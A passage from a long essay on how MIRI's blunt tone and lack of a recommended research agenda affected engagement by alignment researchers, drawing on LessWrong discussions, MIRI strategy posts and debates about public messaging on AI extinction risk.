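His first reason was that turning his notes into a proper post would have taken a lot of work, and he had decided it wasn't worth it. Second, he was trying to start a career in a field where he had no name, and he feared that readers would dismiss his opinions as the ramblings of a self-impressed newcomer. Third, he had expected, correctly, that someone more established would write a better rebuttal. Fourth, he felt a general anxiety about posting his thoughts. Fifth, he thought the List of Lethalities was somewhere between unhelpful and harmful, he was "pretty mad about it", and he worried that his reply would sound angrier than he would want on reflection. The sixth reason, which he put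 at about 1 percent of his hesitation and included because it was funny, was that he would soon be teaching a Harvard course on MIRI's style of decision theory. He had thought of inviting Yudkowsky to give a guest lecture, and didn't want Yudkowsky to know him as the person who had written an angry list.

These details fit Samuel Marks, though this is an inference. Marks received his doctorate in mathematics from Harvard in May 2023, according to his Harvard page, *Samuel Marks*. He had joined the summer 2022 cohort of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and MATS's profile *Sam Marks* says he leads a safety team at Anthropic. If Marks was the student, the witness now works at a frontier lab.

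The student's testimony is unusually good because he wrote it within weeks of the decision and ranked several motives, where most people would have given one. But it only modestly supports the charge against MIRI's tone. He was angry at a post he considered unhelpful, and he didn't say how much of his anger was about its tone. If the effort involved was enough to make him keep the list private, he would have done so even if Yudkowsky's post had been more courteous.

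The student's fear for his reputation is harder to assess, because Yudkowsky's manner may have helped make disagreement look risky. The student didn't say so. He said that LessWrong got a fair number of posts by people with a shallow grasp of alignment, and he didn't blame readers for expecting his to be another. Others in the discussion blamed Yudkowsky. One argued that when a very well-respected figure writes a long, angry post about how useless everyone else's attempts are, people stop proposing plans because they don't want to add noise or have him think they're stupid.

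Yudkowsky doubted that this explained the case under discussion, because a person intimidated in that way would be unlikely to write a list of disagreements with him. He thought someone who wrote one and then hid it was probably afraid of pushback from other people too. Another commenter replied that this was exactly what happens when a community's leader condescends to people who ask questions, because others learn to do the same. The commenter quoted the opening of an answer Yudkowsky had given that April: "As a minor token of how much you're missing".

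In this account, a dismissive answer can deter newcomers without hurting anyone's feelings. They only have to see someone else get one and conclude that being wrong has serious consequences. That seems plausible, and it would affect junior researchers far more than someone like Christiano. It would also be very hard to detect, because a newcomer might sincerely say that the post was too much effort.

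Others in the same discussion gave different reasons for not responding, or had a different experience. One had read the List, disagreed with several parts of it and written nothing, because they thought Yudkowsky's whole picture of how values arise in a learning system was mistaken and didn't expect a reply to be useful. Another guessed that the usual reasons for not publishing mattered more than fear of high-status people, and thought LessWrong was good at welcoming high-quality criticism. One person wrote that they would have taken their own plans to Yudkowsky before anyone else, because he plainly made no effort to seem professional or impressive, which made it easier to tell what he was really after.

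In terms of the three meanings of engagement, the student read the List closely, answered it publicly only after Christiano had, and went on into alignment research. At most, the tone may have kept the public from seeing a list that Christiano's post partly duplicated.

He also spoke up only because Christiano's post showed him he wasn't alone and Yudkowsky happened to ask. A researcher who closed the page in disgust and never returned would have left no comment, and neither would one who found the argument weak and went back to work. Comment threads can therefore show that some people felt put off, but not what share of the silent researchers stayed silent for that reason.

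### Turner's conversation with Soares

In October 2023 Alex Turner, the alignment researcher who thinks Yudkowsky is asking the wrong questions, gave a much harsher account in a LessWrong thread about what it was like to discuss alignment with Nate Soares. The thread began in the comments on Thomas Kwa's description of his time doing research with MIRI, and a moderator moved it to a separate page, *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience*.

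Turner talked with Soares alone for about an hour and a half on 19 July 2022. Drawing on his notes and emails, he reported that Soares repeatedly said he had "not yet ruled out" some uncharitable explanation of Turner's reasoning. Soares had explained that his polite statements weren't getting the point across. Turner had admired Soares until then. He wrote that the conversation "killed my excitement for engaging with the MIRI-sphere" and punctured his enthusiasm for alignment theory, and that he would have given up a tenth of his liquid savings to erase the conversation. He complained more mildly that Yudkowsky would state debatable things as though they were obvious and then decline to elaborate.

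Memories can distort in fifteen months, but Soares's own description of the conversation is nearly as unflattering. He thought an onlooker would have said that he was "visibly flustered, visibly frustrated", raised his voice, and was mean in several of his replies. Soon after the conversation, he apologised and wrote that he should obviously warn people about his style before discussing their ideas. In 2023 the two men argued over whether he had done so. Soares said he had tried warnings and found that they did little, and that he got better results from lying on the floor in a funny hat when a discussion got heated.

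He disputed that he had broken the community's norms. He argued that people bring different rules to a conversation, and that each side had violated something the other considered basic. He accepted more of the responsibility because he was more senior. He also distinguished the frustration he had shown Turner from the despair he later showed a team he advised. He thought academics who have no hope for a colleague's work usually hide this from the colleague or from themselves. He was unwilling to do that, so he was trying to hold conversations while visibly hopeless, and he knew of no established etiquette for it.

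This suggests that tone and certainty are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Someone who thinks almost all alignment research is beside the point, and won't pretend otherwise, will find it hard to listen to an explanation of such research without looking pained, and the researcher explaining it may mistake that look for contempt. Soares would probably have been easier to talk to if he had thought doom less likely, even if his manners had been the same.

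One commenter replied that academics often tell each other a project is hopeless and still leave the other person feeling respected. Another thought this asked too much and gave an example. A researcher proposes an idea, and a critic points out a flaw and says it's one instance of a general problem. The researcher patches the flaw. The critic says the general problem remains and asks to skip the next few rounds of patching. The researcher feels dismissed, though the critic may be right and has said nothing rude. Turner answered that he wasn't asking for grace or subtlety, only that people not be overtly rude and aggressive to someone who hasn't agreed to it.

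Turner also made the practical argument that a person who wants to convince others shouldn't punish them for talking to him. He said he would have been more open to Soares's views if Soares had behaved even somewhat reasonably. No witness makes a more direct claim about lost engagement, but it is still a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Turner had gone into the meeting with a rival theory of how minds come to value things, and more than a year later he suspected that Soares still hadn't understood it. With views that far apart, they might have given up on each other even if the conversation had been polite.

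Some people defended Soares, though few defended that particular conversation. One person who had worked with him found him about as respectful as Kwa, but admitted to being unusually compatible with his style. Another objected that the demand for warnings was one-sided, since blunt people would have to announce that they might hurt someone's feelings, but people who police tone would never have to announce that they might silence someone's view. The same commenter thought the real problem with stating debatable claims as obvious was that nobody could check them, and that bad feelings were a distraction. A third would reward insight at least thirty times as heavily as they would punish rudeness.

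A fourth commenter doubted that Soares communicated badly at all. They thought he explained his sensible ideas well but was wrong about important things, and that wrong ideas tend to look badly explained. If so, some of what researchers remember as a problem of tone was a disagreement that neither side could resolve. A politer tone would have made the disagreement more pleasant but would not have made MIRI more convincing.

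Peter Barnett (not the Matthew Barnett who calls MIRI's theory unfalsifiable) gave the most balanced account. He was on the team Soares advised, which Kwa says spent more than 200 hours talking with Soares. Barnett wrote that Soares could steamroll people until they gave up on a point, and often answered the dumbest version of what they had said. He thought Soares could have given almost exactly the same feedback without making anyone feel bad for asking. But he was grateful for the mentoring, felt he and most of his teammates now thought better about alignment, and would probably join the project again. He had also come to understand part of a view of the problem that hardly anyone outside MIRI held, and he thought that view was very hard to work out from MIRI's public writing.

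Barnett found the tone painful, but the way he thought really changed. Turner had one bad conversation and didn't want another. Barnett had joined a research project, so he had a reason to go back the next day. A lab researcher with a job elsewhere is in Turner's position and can avoid a second conversation.

Most lab researchers knew MIRI mainly through its writing, where Yudkowsky's manner matters more than Soares's. Yudkowsky seems to have been gentler in person than in his prose. One participant in the 2023 discussion had heard him spend about an hour taking a small group through ideas he had already published at length. The participant noticed no condescension and felt that he just wanted his listeners to understand the problem.

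### Hadfield-Menell and the forum around MIRI

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI safety researcher now at MIT, says people who misunderstood his work wore him down. In 2016 he published a model called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with Stuart Russell and others. In this model, a robot tries to help a person whose goals it must learn from the person's behavior. Hadfield-Menell meant it as a precise language for stating alignment problems and comparing proposed solutions, and did not claim that it solved alignment.

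About a decade later, in a public, days-long argument on Twitter, he said that people from the LessWrong community had spent years seeking him out at his laboratory, workshops and conferences to tell him it didn't. In person he could often persuade them eventually, but it was hard to get them to stop being adversarial, a problem he never had with students or other academics. He chose not to post on LessWrong because he expected the same there. The experience still affects how much he cites the site and whether he sends his students to it.

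Hadfield-Menell's complaint is mostly about the wider forum, and it involves MIRI through Yudkowsky's influence. He came to think that the people who argued with him were repeating what they thought Yudkowsky believed, so he had never had a chance of convincing them. As an example of what might keep an academic away, he cited a comment in which Yudkowsky answered another researcher's post by stating "the reigning orthodoxy among the Wise". Lawrence Chan, a former graduate student in the same Berkeley research group, criticized MIRI more directly. He thought it deserved part of the blame because it had treated the work rather uncharitably, in person and in writing. He also thought the Berkeley group hadn't tried very hard to explain itself.

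Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, counted more than a hundred posts about the model and at least five hundred comments, but could find no comment by Hadfield-Menell. He had spent over fifty hours on the model himself. He also pointed out that Russell, by far the better-known author, had promoted the approach in a popular book and in talks as something much closer to a solution, so people had reason to criticise it as one. After several days, Habryka conceded that hardly anyone had engaged with the model in the way Hadfield-Menell intended, and said he found that sad.

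The public record therefore doesn't support a claim that the forum ignored the work. It can't show what people said to a graduate student in hallways ten years ago, which is where Hadfield-Menell places most of the trouble. Chan added that conference reviewers often made the same mistake about the model, as did some people in the Berkeley group itself, and neither group can have picked it up from Yudkowsky's tone. But the expectation of a hostile reception did keep the person best able to correct the misreading away from the place where most of it was happening in public.

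Hadfield-Menell, who stayed in alignment research himself, told of an economist who had published a theoretical paper on alignment and posted about it on LessWrong. Readers there attacked his assumptions and would not consider what followed from them. As far as Hadfield-Menell knows, the economist never worked on the problem again. This is the only case in these accounts of someone leaving the subject altogether, and it is second-hand. Hadfield-Menell would not name him, so nobody could look up the thread and judge how harsh it was.

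Michael Cohen, another researcher who joined the argument, distinguished rudeness from lack of interest, which other people's accounts tend to conflate. He had designed an agent, admittedly an impractical one, and proved that it would regard human extinction as the worst possible outcome. He didn't feel that anyone on LessWrong had treated him rudely. They weren't interested in the result, which more politeness would not have changed, and he suspected that this was partly because accepting it would have meant lowering their p(doom).

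None of these men spoke as a lab employee, but their circle overlaps with the labs. Chan reported that four former members of the Berkeley group went to Google DeepMind, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI, but did not report what they thought of MIRI. Still, a bad reputation among a few dozen graduate students can spread widely in a field this small.

### The potted plant

Late in 2025 an admirer of Yudkowsky's writing, who was deciding whether to donate to MIRI, asked on LessWrong whether his abrasive comments served some purpose. MIRI now devoted itself to communication, and the admirer couldn't see how insults helped. As they remembered it, Yudkowsky had recently said that people had the intelligence of a houseplant if they shortened their AI timelines only after ChatGPT came out. The admirer had also noticed, when recommending the 2025 book, that people's opinions of Yudkowsky affected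 their willingness to read it.

Yudkowsky replied that they had misquoted him. Somebody had asked whether people got credit for saying, in 2025, that advanced AI was less than thirty years away, and he had answered that saying so only showed more intelligence than a potted plant. The exchange probably took place under his post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. In that post he asked about Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. He wanted to know whether, before ChatGPT appeared, it had let people who expected AI sooner or thought ruin more likely direct substantial money. A forecast from 2025 was irrelevant to that question, and one of his defenders thought the questioner hadn't read the post.

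The admirer accepted the correction, and Yudkowsky was right about the quotation. Taken literally, the remark ranks the forecasters above the plant. But readers had voted it down to minus 43, the only negative score on the page, so many of them had evidently heard an insult too. Yudkowsky had also told the admirer to ask a language model to explain the difference if they couldn't see it, and the admirer found this insulting as well.

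Yudkowsky wrote that being very polite about the house burning down "wasn't working". He granted that being less polite might not work either, but said it took less time. The main plan was for other people to address the audiences he put off. He added that he was tired and would stop talking if people insisted that he be polite.

Others defended Yudkowsky. One argued that a writer who is impatient with foolish criticism gives critics a reason to read him carefully before they reply. The same person thought that Yudkowsky had been politer and more hopeful in earlier years without changing what people did, and that the harsher approach had got more of them to take the prospect of extinction seriously. Habryka, who thinks Yudkowsky is careful about most of what he publishes, said that nearly everyone who argues online a lot ends up snapping at people. He could recall no such lapses in the 2025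 book or its supplement. Another suggestion was that some conduct, such as a car dealer cheating desperate customers, deserves public contempt because contempt warns everybody else.

The important claim, that harshness worked better, is hard to test because ChatGPT appeared within months of "Death with Dignity" and the List of Lethalities. Interest in AI risk would surely have grown afterwards even if Yudkowsky had been courteous. The argument about careful readers also has a problem, because expecting a sharp answer would deter the graduate student with his private list as well as the lazy critic.

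One critic, a regular contributor to the discussion, reread about a hundred of their own recent comments and estimated that Yudkowsky was typically as snappish as they were in their worst 2 percent. Another thought irritability was normal online, but that Yudkowsky stood out because he insulted his allies, meaning the effective altruism movement, which had funded and staffed much of AI safety. Habryka answered that Yudkowsky doesn't regard the movement as an ally, or at least not as a good one. That explains the insults, but many lab safety researchers entered the field through the movement and would easily have known whom he meant.

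One participant objected that Yudkowsky could hardly treat his manner as unchangeable when he was MIRI's best-known voice and MIRI now aimed to persuade the public and policymakers. Yudkowsky answered that he had already tried to change when he was younger, less tired and better able to learn, and had no reason to expect more from "the 13th try".

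## Did MIRI refuse to say what researchers should work on?

Critics say that MIRI never offered a project to lab researchers who read Yudkowsky and came to agree with him. A gentler style would not have told those researchers what to work on. Some critics mean that MIRI had research directions and refused to share them. Others mean that it had none, or that it named only things no lab would do. Each claim is roughly true of a different period.

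### Private by default

In 2018 MIRI was excited about a research programme and decided to keep most of the results private. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Soares called the research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI was partly afraid that its research would help people build dangerous AI sooner. It was trying to work out what it means for a system to optimize for something, and how to aim such a system at a chosen goal. Soares compared the insights this might produce to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which computes an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing it wouldn't speed up AI development. Probability theory can't recognise a cat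 in a photograph by itself, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it. MIRI should spread its insights as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, but spreading them might do harm if they were like probability theory. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which they would resemble.

The same worry also hindered MIRI's own thinking. Its researchers shied away from ideas they hadn't yet checked for danger, and said they thought more freely at closed retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group.

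Soares also doubted that outsiders were missing much. He compared MIRI's notes to Michael Faraday's laboratory journals, which held hundreds of pages of intuitions about electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later turned into a few equations. Most people in the field, he wrote, "look at us kind of funny" when MIRI gets excited about its results. If they had shared MIRI's confusions, keeping quiet would have felt like a much greater loss to him. Other researchers' indifference was therefore one reason MIRI kept quiet, and doing so can't have made them more interested.

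Soares acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism. It would also do less to speed up the work of researchers elsewhere, which is the loss critics complain about, but Soares wrote that he wasn't very worried about that. He did call the damage to collaboration with like-minded outsiders a real drawback, and invited them to get in touch or apply for a job.

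The word "refused" fits these years best, though MIRI did name its research themes. It wanted new foundations for optimization that people could understand and steer, as an alternative to gradient descent. It also kept publishing some work, which in 2020 included Cartesian frames, a mathematical treatment of where an agent ends and its environment begins, and a survey by Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. A lab researcher could have used Hubinger's survey immediately. The private programme would probably have been less useful to them, since MIRI thought systems built on then-current principles would be too opaque to align, and its researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language that few people in machine learning use.

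### "I don't know"

MIRI's leaders lost faith in the private programme in December 2020. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that he wasn't sure whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. Outsiders knew too little to help him decide. One later said they knew only that the programme involved Haskell programmers.

When MIRI had just given up on its own main project, it reported that it was no less pessimistic about the alternatives and that its next work would probably not resemble the directions popular elsewhere. It was considering several possibilities, such as hosting a number of unrelated approaches or committing to an entirely new one. From this point on, it is much more accurate to say that MIRI had no recommendation for researchers than that it refused to give one.

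The best evidence is Yudkowsky's September 2021 chat with invited guests, which MIRI published that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. Nearly all the guests wrote anonymously. One asked how he would reassign the researchers present if he were dictator, and he said the first answer that came to mind was "I don't know." Another guest said they would love more direction on where to put their efforts. Yudkowsky asked what other people were supposed to do about alignment "when I'm not sure what to try there myself".

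His replies to the guests' suggestions show why he had so little to offer. One guest proposed using AI only on well-specified problems, with human supervisors who understand why an action is good before they approve it. Yudkowsky agreed that people could do plenty with AI on those terms, but he thought none of it would be powerful enough to stop another company, or a government that had stolen the code, from building a lethal system within a couple of years. An AI that could design molecular machines might be powerful enough, but no supervisor could tell by looking at its designs whether they were safe. He was asking for a system strong enough to end the danger and trustworthy without inspection, and he knew of no research that led to one. When a guest argued that people solve big problems by solving many small ones, he suspected that the guest just expected to have more time.

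Yudkowsky did praise some work, though most of the praise was backhanded. He thought Christiano's ideas were all wrong, but called him one of the few people trying to have foundational ideas at all, and said that with ten more like him "something might go right". He expected Chris Olah of Anthropic, who studies the insides of neural networks, to get too little done too late, but thought Olah was at least on a path to something important. He credited Stuart Armstrong with good work on the shutdown problem, which is how to build an AI that lets people switch it off. He also credited Jessica Taylor, formerly of MIRI, with quantilization, in which an AI picks at random from its better options, because the top option may score highest only because of a flaw in the scoring. The rest of the field's work seemed to him "mostly fake or pointless or predictable".

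Few people will read "far too little done far too late" as career advice, though a determined reader could have found a recommendation there, most obviously to join Olah, who worked at a frontier lab. One alignment researcher replied angrily that the chat was dismissive of nearly everybody, didn't help anyone fix their approach, and left newcomers thinking that nobody was doing valuable work. The researcher had mentored three people who wrongly believed they had to master advanced mathematics before contributing.

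After an exchange with a MIRI employee, the researcher decided they had partly misread Yudkowsky. They had taken him to mean that the work was worthless and the people doing it were only pretending to care. They now took him to mean that the work might be interesting but brought nobody noticeably closer to solving the problem. The employee said this judgment applied to MIRI's own work too. Clearing this up took many messages, and most readers of the chat had no such exchange.

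Yudkowsky also wanted the labs to support secret research. He had a few machine learning ideas, which he called "stupid" and didn't describe, but testing them would take a sizeable project whose members he could trust and who would publish nothing. He would have been interested if Anthropic had let him work with five of its people, isolated from everyone else, or if DeepMind had let senior researchers form small, closed groups that perhaps reported only to Hassabis. Even without his involvement, he wanted labs to promote people who kept their discoveries secret, because he thought each published advance shortened the time left before AGI.

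This was a specific proposal, and one guest thought it mainly needed trustworthy people and money for computing. But an ordinary safety researcher couldn't act on it, because only a lab's leaders could set up such a group. Yudkowsky himself doubted that Anthropic had the time or interest.

He was much less enthusiastic about the idea that MIRI later adopted. When a guest asked whether stirring up public fear of AI research was hopeless, he asked what a delay of three months or two years would achieve if everyone died at the end. He also worried that officials would respond by deciding that their own country had to build AGI first. In 2021, then, MIRI's most prominent thinker expected such a campaign to backfire, and MIRI was not hiding a plan for a halt from researchers.

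### What "Death with Dignity" asked people to do

"Death with Dignity" instructs readers to choose projects by how much they raise the log-odds of humanity's survival, even though it announces that survival is out of reach. Yudkowsky measured dignity in bits, one for each doubling of the odds. Going from a 1 percent chance of survival to about 2 percent adds one bit, as does going from 50 percent to 67 percent.

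The log-odds scale makes small gains look larger to a person who thinks doom is nearly certain. Moving the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 percent adds only a tenth of a percentage point, which can seem too little to work for, but it counts as a full bit of dignity. The scale doesn't change which project is best, because whatever raises the probability most also raises the log-odds most.

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximize the log-odds of survival, but he thought Yudkowsky's framing would sap their motivation to do it. He preferred "play to your outs", a card-game expression for working out which cards could still save a losing game and playing for those. This is more cheerful, but a card player knows which cards might still turn up, and neither Ladish nor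 Yudkowsky could tell a researcher which of the available projects corresponded to those cards.

Because the post appeared on 1 April, readers also argued about how much of it was a joke. A MIRI employee posted a clarification that Yudkowsky and Soares had both endorsed. It said that the post was sincere except for the title and the final answer, which half pretended that the rest was a joke. It also said that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, did not require its researchers to adopt Yudkowsky's outlook, and let them choose their own directions without his or Soares's approval. The employee had surveyed the research staff a year earlier. Only five replied, and their estimates of the chance of disaster ranged from 66 to 98 percent.

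The reader who had raised the question thanked the employee but said that something else was bothering people. Yudkowsky seemed to think that most other approaches, like MIRI's own, would fail. The reader asked what that meant for other researchers, if not that they should give up or join MIRI, and said that the lack of an answer had left some of them feeling abandoned.

The employee replied, this time without claiming Yudkowsky's endorsement, that people could try to understand what goes on inside current models or look for training methods that produce more understandable ones. They could also try to resolve the field's major disagreements, recruit physicists with fresh ideas, or build teams that were excellent at machine-learning experiments and would be ready if someone had a breakthrough. A lab researcher could have started on several of these that week. But the list was in a reply beneath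 a post with a far gloomier message, and the employee suspected that Yudkowsky might disagree with part of it. MIRI published no official update to its strategy between December 2020 and January 2024.

### A halt and an off-switch

In January 2024 MIRI made an international halt its official aim, as Yudkowsky had urged in TIME the year before. If governments weren't ready for that, it wanted them to build an "off-switch". In its communications strategy that May, MIRI (2024) explained that this meant labs and governments should plan ahead, set up international controls on computing power that could stop any dangerous AI project, and agree on quick procedures for using them. MIRI created several new teams to carry out its strategy, including one for technical governance research, and reported on their progress at the end of the year (MIRI, 2024).

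Yudkowsky and Soares had earlier not known what alignment researchers should try, but by now they thought humanity shouldn't be trying to solve alignment yet. They wanted people to first find ways to make humans more intelligent, for instance by uploading (running a copy of a human brain on a computer), and to leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. This is a research direction, but a neuroscientist could do more with it than a safety researcher at OpenAI.

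Other people at MIRI had more hope for alignment research, and MIRI continued to fund some. For researchers and engineers who didn't meet its own unusual requirements, MIRI's advice, given in a footnote, was often to apply to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs alignment experiments.

The fairest description of MIRI's approach since 2023 is that it "named things labs would not do." A halt would end a frontier lab's main business. The off-switch would require less of a lab, which could build part of it alone, such as a procedure for stopping its own training runs, although the international controls depend on governments. MIRI asked individual supporters to talk about the danger with friends and family, share its introductory material, vote with AI in mind, and apply for its jobs. None of these requests was specific to lab employees or made use of what they know.

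Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, who wrote the dissenting note in the January announcement, wanted MIRI to do technical work in support of regulation, including work on safety standards and scientific methods for basing rules on measurements. Regulators would need something like this to decide when to use an off-switch, and lab researchers could have helped develop it because they work directly with the models.

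### "If they're right, we're doomed anyway"

A reader can accept most of MIRI's case and still ignore it when choosing what to work on. One researcher MIRI used to pay wrote that its extreme pessimism naturally leads people to think that if MIRI is right, we're doomed anyway, so they might as well assume it's wrong. The researcher also thought that when MIRI declared defeat, many people concluded that all research in its mathematical style was hopeless too.

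Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher thinks MIRI is 80 percent likely to be right about how hard alignment is. Safety work at a lab would add 0.1 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival if MIRI is right, and 1 point if it is wrong. The expected gain is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.28 points, so if the only alternative is to do nothing, the researcher will stay at the lab. Because 0.20 of those 0.28 points come from the possibility that MIRI is wrong, even someone who mostly believes MIRI will sensibly plan for that possibility.

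Stronger arguments for doom don't change this. The expected gain from lab work falls from 0.82 points at 20 percent confidence in MIRI to about 0.15 at 95 percent, but lab work still beats doing nothing, so MIRI could win the debate without getting anyone to change jobs.

Now suppose the researcher learns of another option, campaigning for a halt, which would add 0.5 points if MIRI is right and nothing if it is wrong. Its expected gain is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40 points, which is more than the 0.28 from lab work. Learning about this option changes the researcher's choice, even though their opinion of MIRI's arguments is the same as before.

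With these gains, campaigning comes out ahead only for researchers who already largely agree with MIRI, meaning they are more than about 71 percent confident that it is right. At 50 percent, lab work is worth 0.55 points and campaigning 0.25. Someone who doubts that one more campaigner would make much difference might put the gain from campaigning if MIRI is right at 0.2 points instead of 0.5, and stay at the lab even at 80 percent. To influence the many lab researchers who think MIRI is probably wrong, MIRI would have had to name work worth doing whether or not it is right. The employee's list of April 2022 and Thiergart's proposal both come closer to that than a halt does.

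Christiano objects to the reasoning itself. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he agrees with Yudkowsky that people shouldn't say they might as well assume there's hope, and then act as if they live in a specific, unlikely world where alignment is easy. Even if alignment turns out to be easy, they will probably have guessed wrong about why. He thinks it works better in practice to raise the log-odds of success in general, which puts people in a position to use whatever lucky breaks they get.

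The same invented numbers can illustrate Christiano's point. Suppose alignment could turn out to be easy in five equally likely ways, and the researcher's project helps in only one of them. The project's average gain if MIRI is wrong is then 0.2 points instead of 1, and its overall expected gain falls from 0.28 to 0.12. A less specialised project that added 0.5 points whichever way alignment turned out to be easy, and the same 0.1 points if MIRI is right, would have an expected gain of 0.18. His advice therefore allows a researcher to give weight to the possibility that MIRI is wrong, as long as they don't rely entirely on one favourite version of it.

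Yudkowsky had made much the same argument two months earlier in "Death with Dignity", and added that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. When they meet another piece of bad news, they assume it away too, because they think they'd be doomed otherwise. After three independent assumptions, each with a one in five chance of being true, they are planning for a world with less than a 1 percent chance of being the real one.

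Both men argue well against wishful planning, but maximizing the log-odds is a way to choose between projects, and a researcher has to have some in mind first. Someone who has read that nearly everything in the field is useless, and can't think of anything better, will probably keep doing what they were already doing.

### Did MIRI owe anyone an agenda?

People at MIRI answer that they don't owe anyone a hopeful agenda if none exists. In "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky asked whether MIRI should have picked easy, irrelevant problems where it could pretend to make progress. The employee who wrote the clarification objected to holding a high p(doom) to a stricter standard than a low one, since both are claims about the world and either could be true. During the argument over the 2021 chat, a MIRI employee said people should be free to believe their field is in a bad state.

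This defence seems right about hope. An engineer who finds a crack in a bridge should report it even if she has no idea how to repair it, and "I don't know" was a better answer in 2021 than an invented plan. The defence is weaker for Yudkowsky's verdict on everyone else's plans, since not having a solution is no evidence that other people's attempts will fail. Christiano complained that the List of Lethalities doesn't engage meaningfully with the most serious hopes for solving alignment. He granted that this may not have been its purpose, but thought the omission mattered a good deal for anyone who wanted to assess the probability of doom or help solve the problem.

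A reader of MIRI's 2024 announcement questioned whether anyone could yet know that no good agenda exists. The reader estimated that only ten or twenty people had ever tried to develop an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared basic assumptions. Nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted, and progress seemed impossible until Einstein dropped the idea. The reader wanted more people to try the problem from unfamiliar starting points, and feared that a hopeless atmosphere would discourage them.

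MIRI's answer also leaves out a more modest thing many lab researchers were asking for, which was the best next step for someone in their job, whether or not it was likely to save the world. Yudkowsky's own scale of dignity assumes that some steps are better than others even when the odds are terrible. People at MIRI did suggest such steps, but in a reply to a comment, a footnote and a dissenting note, where a busy lab researcher was unlikely to find them.

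## Why does MIRI say that bluntness is required?

People have often told MIRI's staff to speak more gently. Gretta Duleba became MIRI's communications manager in 2023, and in the communications strategy she wrote the following May, she reported that several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, stay inside the Overton window (the range of opinions that politicians treat as respectable), and build up credibility instead of using it up by sounding weird. Duleba thought they meant well but often took MIRI's staff for country bumpkins who didn't know how politics worked. She answered that MIRI had considered the options and chosen its tone on purpose.

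### The argument in five steps

No single text contains the whole defence, but several by MIRI's staff fit together roughly as follows:

1. If anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, everyone will very probably die, and only drastic action by governments can prevent it.
2. Someone who believes this and talks about AI in public should say so, because talking about a smaller worry instead would mislead people.
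3. The action needed is a worldwide halt, and a hedged message won't persuade anyone to do something so costly.
4. Listeners notice when a speaker is holding back, and they trust the speaker less.
5. Plenty of other groups already speak diplomatically, and hardly anyone gives the full message.

MIRI concludes that it should give the full message. Bensinger and colleagues write that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" could avert the catastrophe. Politicians usually build coalitions by trading concessions, and Duleba fears that this bargaining would make a law meant to keep humanity alive useless. She thinks lawmakers will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children.

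In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book, Soares answers people who would rather campaign about job losses, AI-assisted bioterrorism or data centres' water use. He replies that solutions to those problems mostly don't address superintelligence. He also thinks that when people argue for something they privately consider secondary, they sound slightly off, and listeners decide that they are confused or hiding something. He adds that there may not be time to start with familiar worries and work up to extinction over many years. He and Yudkowsky claim no expertise in effective politicking, however.

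Only the second step is about honesty. Steps three to five are mostly claims about how audiences react and what other groups are doing, and they could be false even if MIRI is right about AI. Someone could test the claims about audiences by giving one group a blunt version of a warning and a similar group a hedged version.

Duleba didn't propose such a test. She wrote that it was hard to measure how well MIRI's op-eds, podcasts and interviews worked, so MIRI would keep trying all of them. When a commenter asked what success would look like, she said the only metric that really mattered was whether we survive, then named some nearer-term signs, such as growing use of MIRI's new website and reports that its materials had helped in policy conversations. These signs might show that people were reading MIRI, but not whether a softer message would have done better. A shortage of staff may partly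 explain the lack of testing, since MIRI's communications team had two people at the start of 2024.

Duleba also says that many people at the more diplomatic organisations agree with MIRI in private and say a watered-down version in public. Outsiders can't check this. It may well be true of some of these people, but it encourages MIRI employees to doubt sincere disagreement. An employee who believes it may assume that a researcher who sincerely puts the chance of doom at 15 percent really thinks it is 90 percent and is afraid to say so.

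### What honesty asks for

In December 2024 Mitch, then six months into a job on MIRI's communications team, described the team's rules in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*. The staff try to come across as alarmed as the situation warrants "(and no more)". They label conjectures, express their uncertainty and avoid arguments they know to be weak. Mitch wrote that respectability may be overrated but credibility isn't. If the staff ask for a halt that might last decades, it is because they think nothing less will work, not because they expect to negotiate down from it.

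These rules allow people who are nearly certain of doom to say so. Following the rules doesn't show that their near-certainty is correct, because an honest person with a bad forecast would follow them too.

A commenter named Seth thought MIRI could be equally honest by saying that nobody knows whether this is safe, since experts' estimates of doom run from about 1 percent to 99 percent. He expected most people to find that alarming enough. He thought that an estimate of 99 percent or more sounds crazy to the public, takes a long argument even to make plausible, and could make the whole warning less credible. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, answered that it would be dishonest for people who really are sure to say "we're really not sure." The employee added that MIRI speaks only for itself and had never claimed to represent the field. Seth replied that accurately reporting other people's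 opinions is as honest as reporting one's own.

Seth seems right about this, as long as MIRI doesn't hide its own view when someone asks. Both sentences are true, so honesty alone doesn't settle which one belongs on the cover of a book. MIRI has to choose based on the effect each would have on an audience.

MIRI also leaves things out. In a comment on MIRI's strategy, Ryan, evidently Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, objected to the phrase "kill everyone". He agreed that an AI takeover would be terrible and might well kill more than a billion people, but he thought it less than 50 percent likely to kill literally everyone. He argued that keeping humans alive might take less than a millionth of a superintelligence's resources, so it would only have to care about us very slightly, or have some bargaining reason to spare us. He also doubted that Yudkowsky and Soares were as committed to the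 claim that literally everyone would die as the slogan implied.

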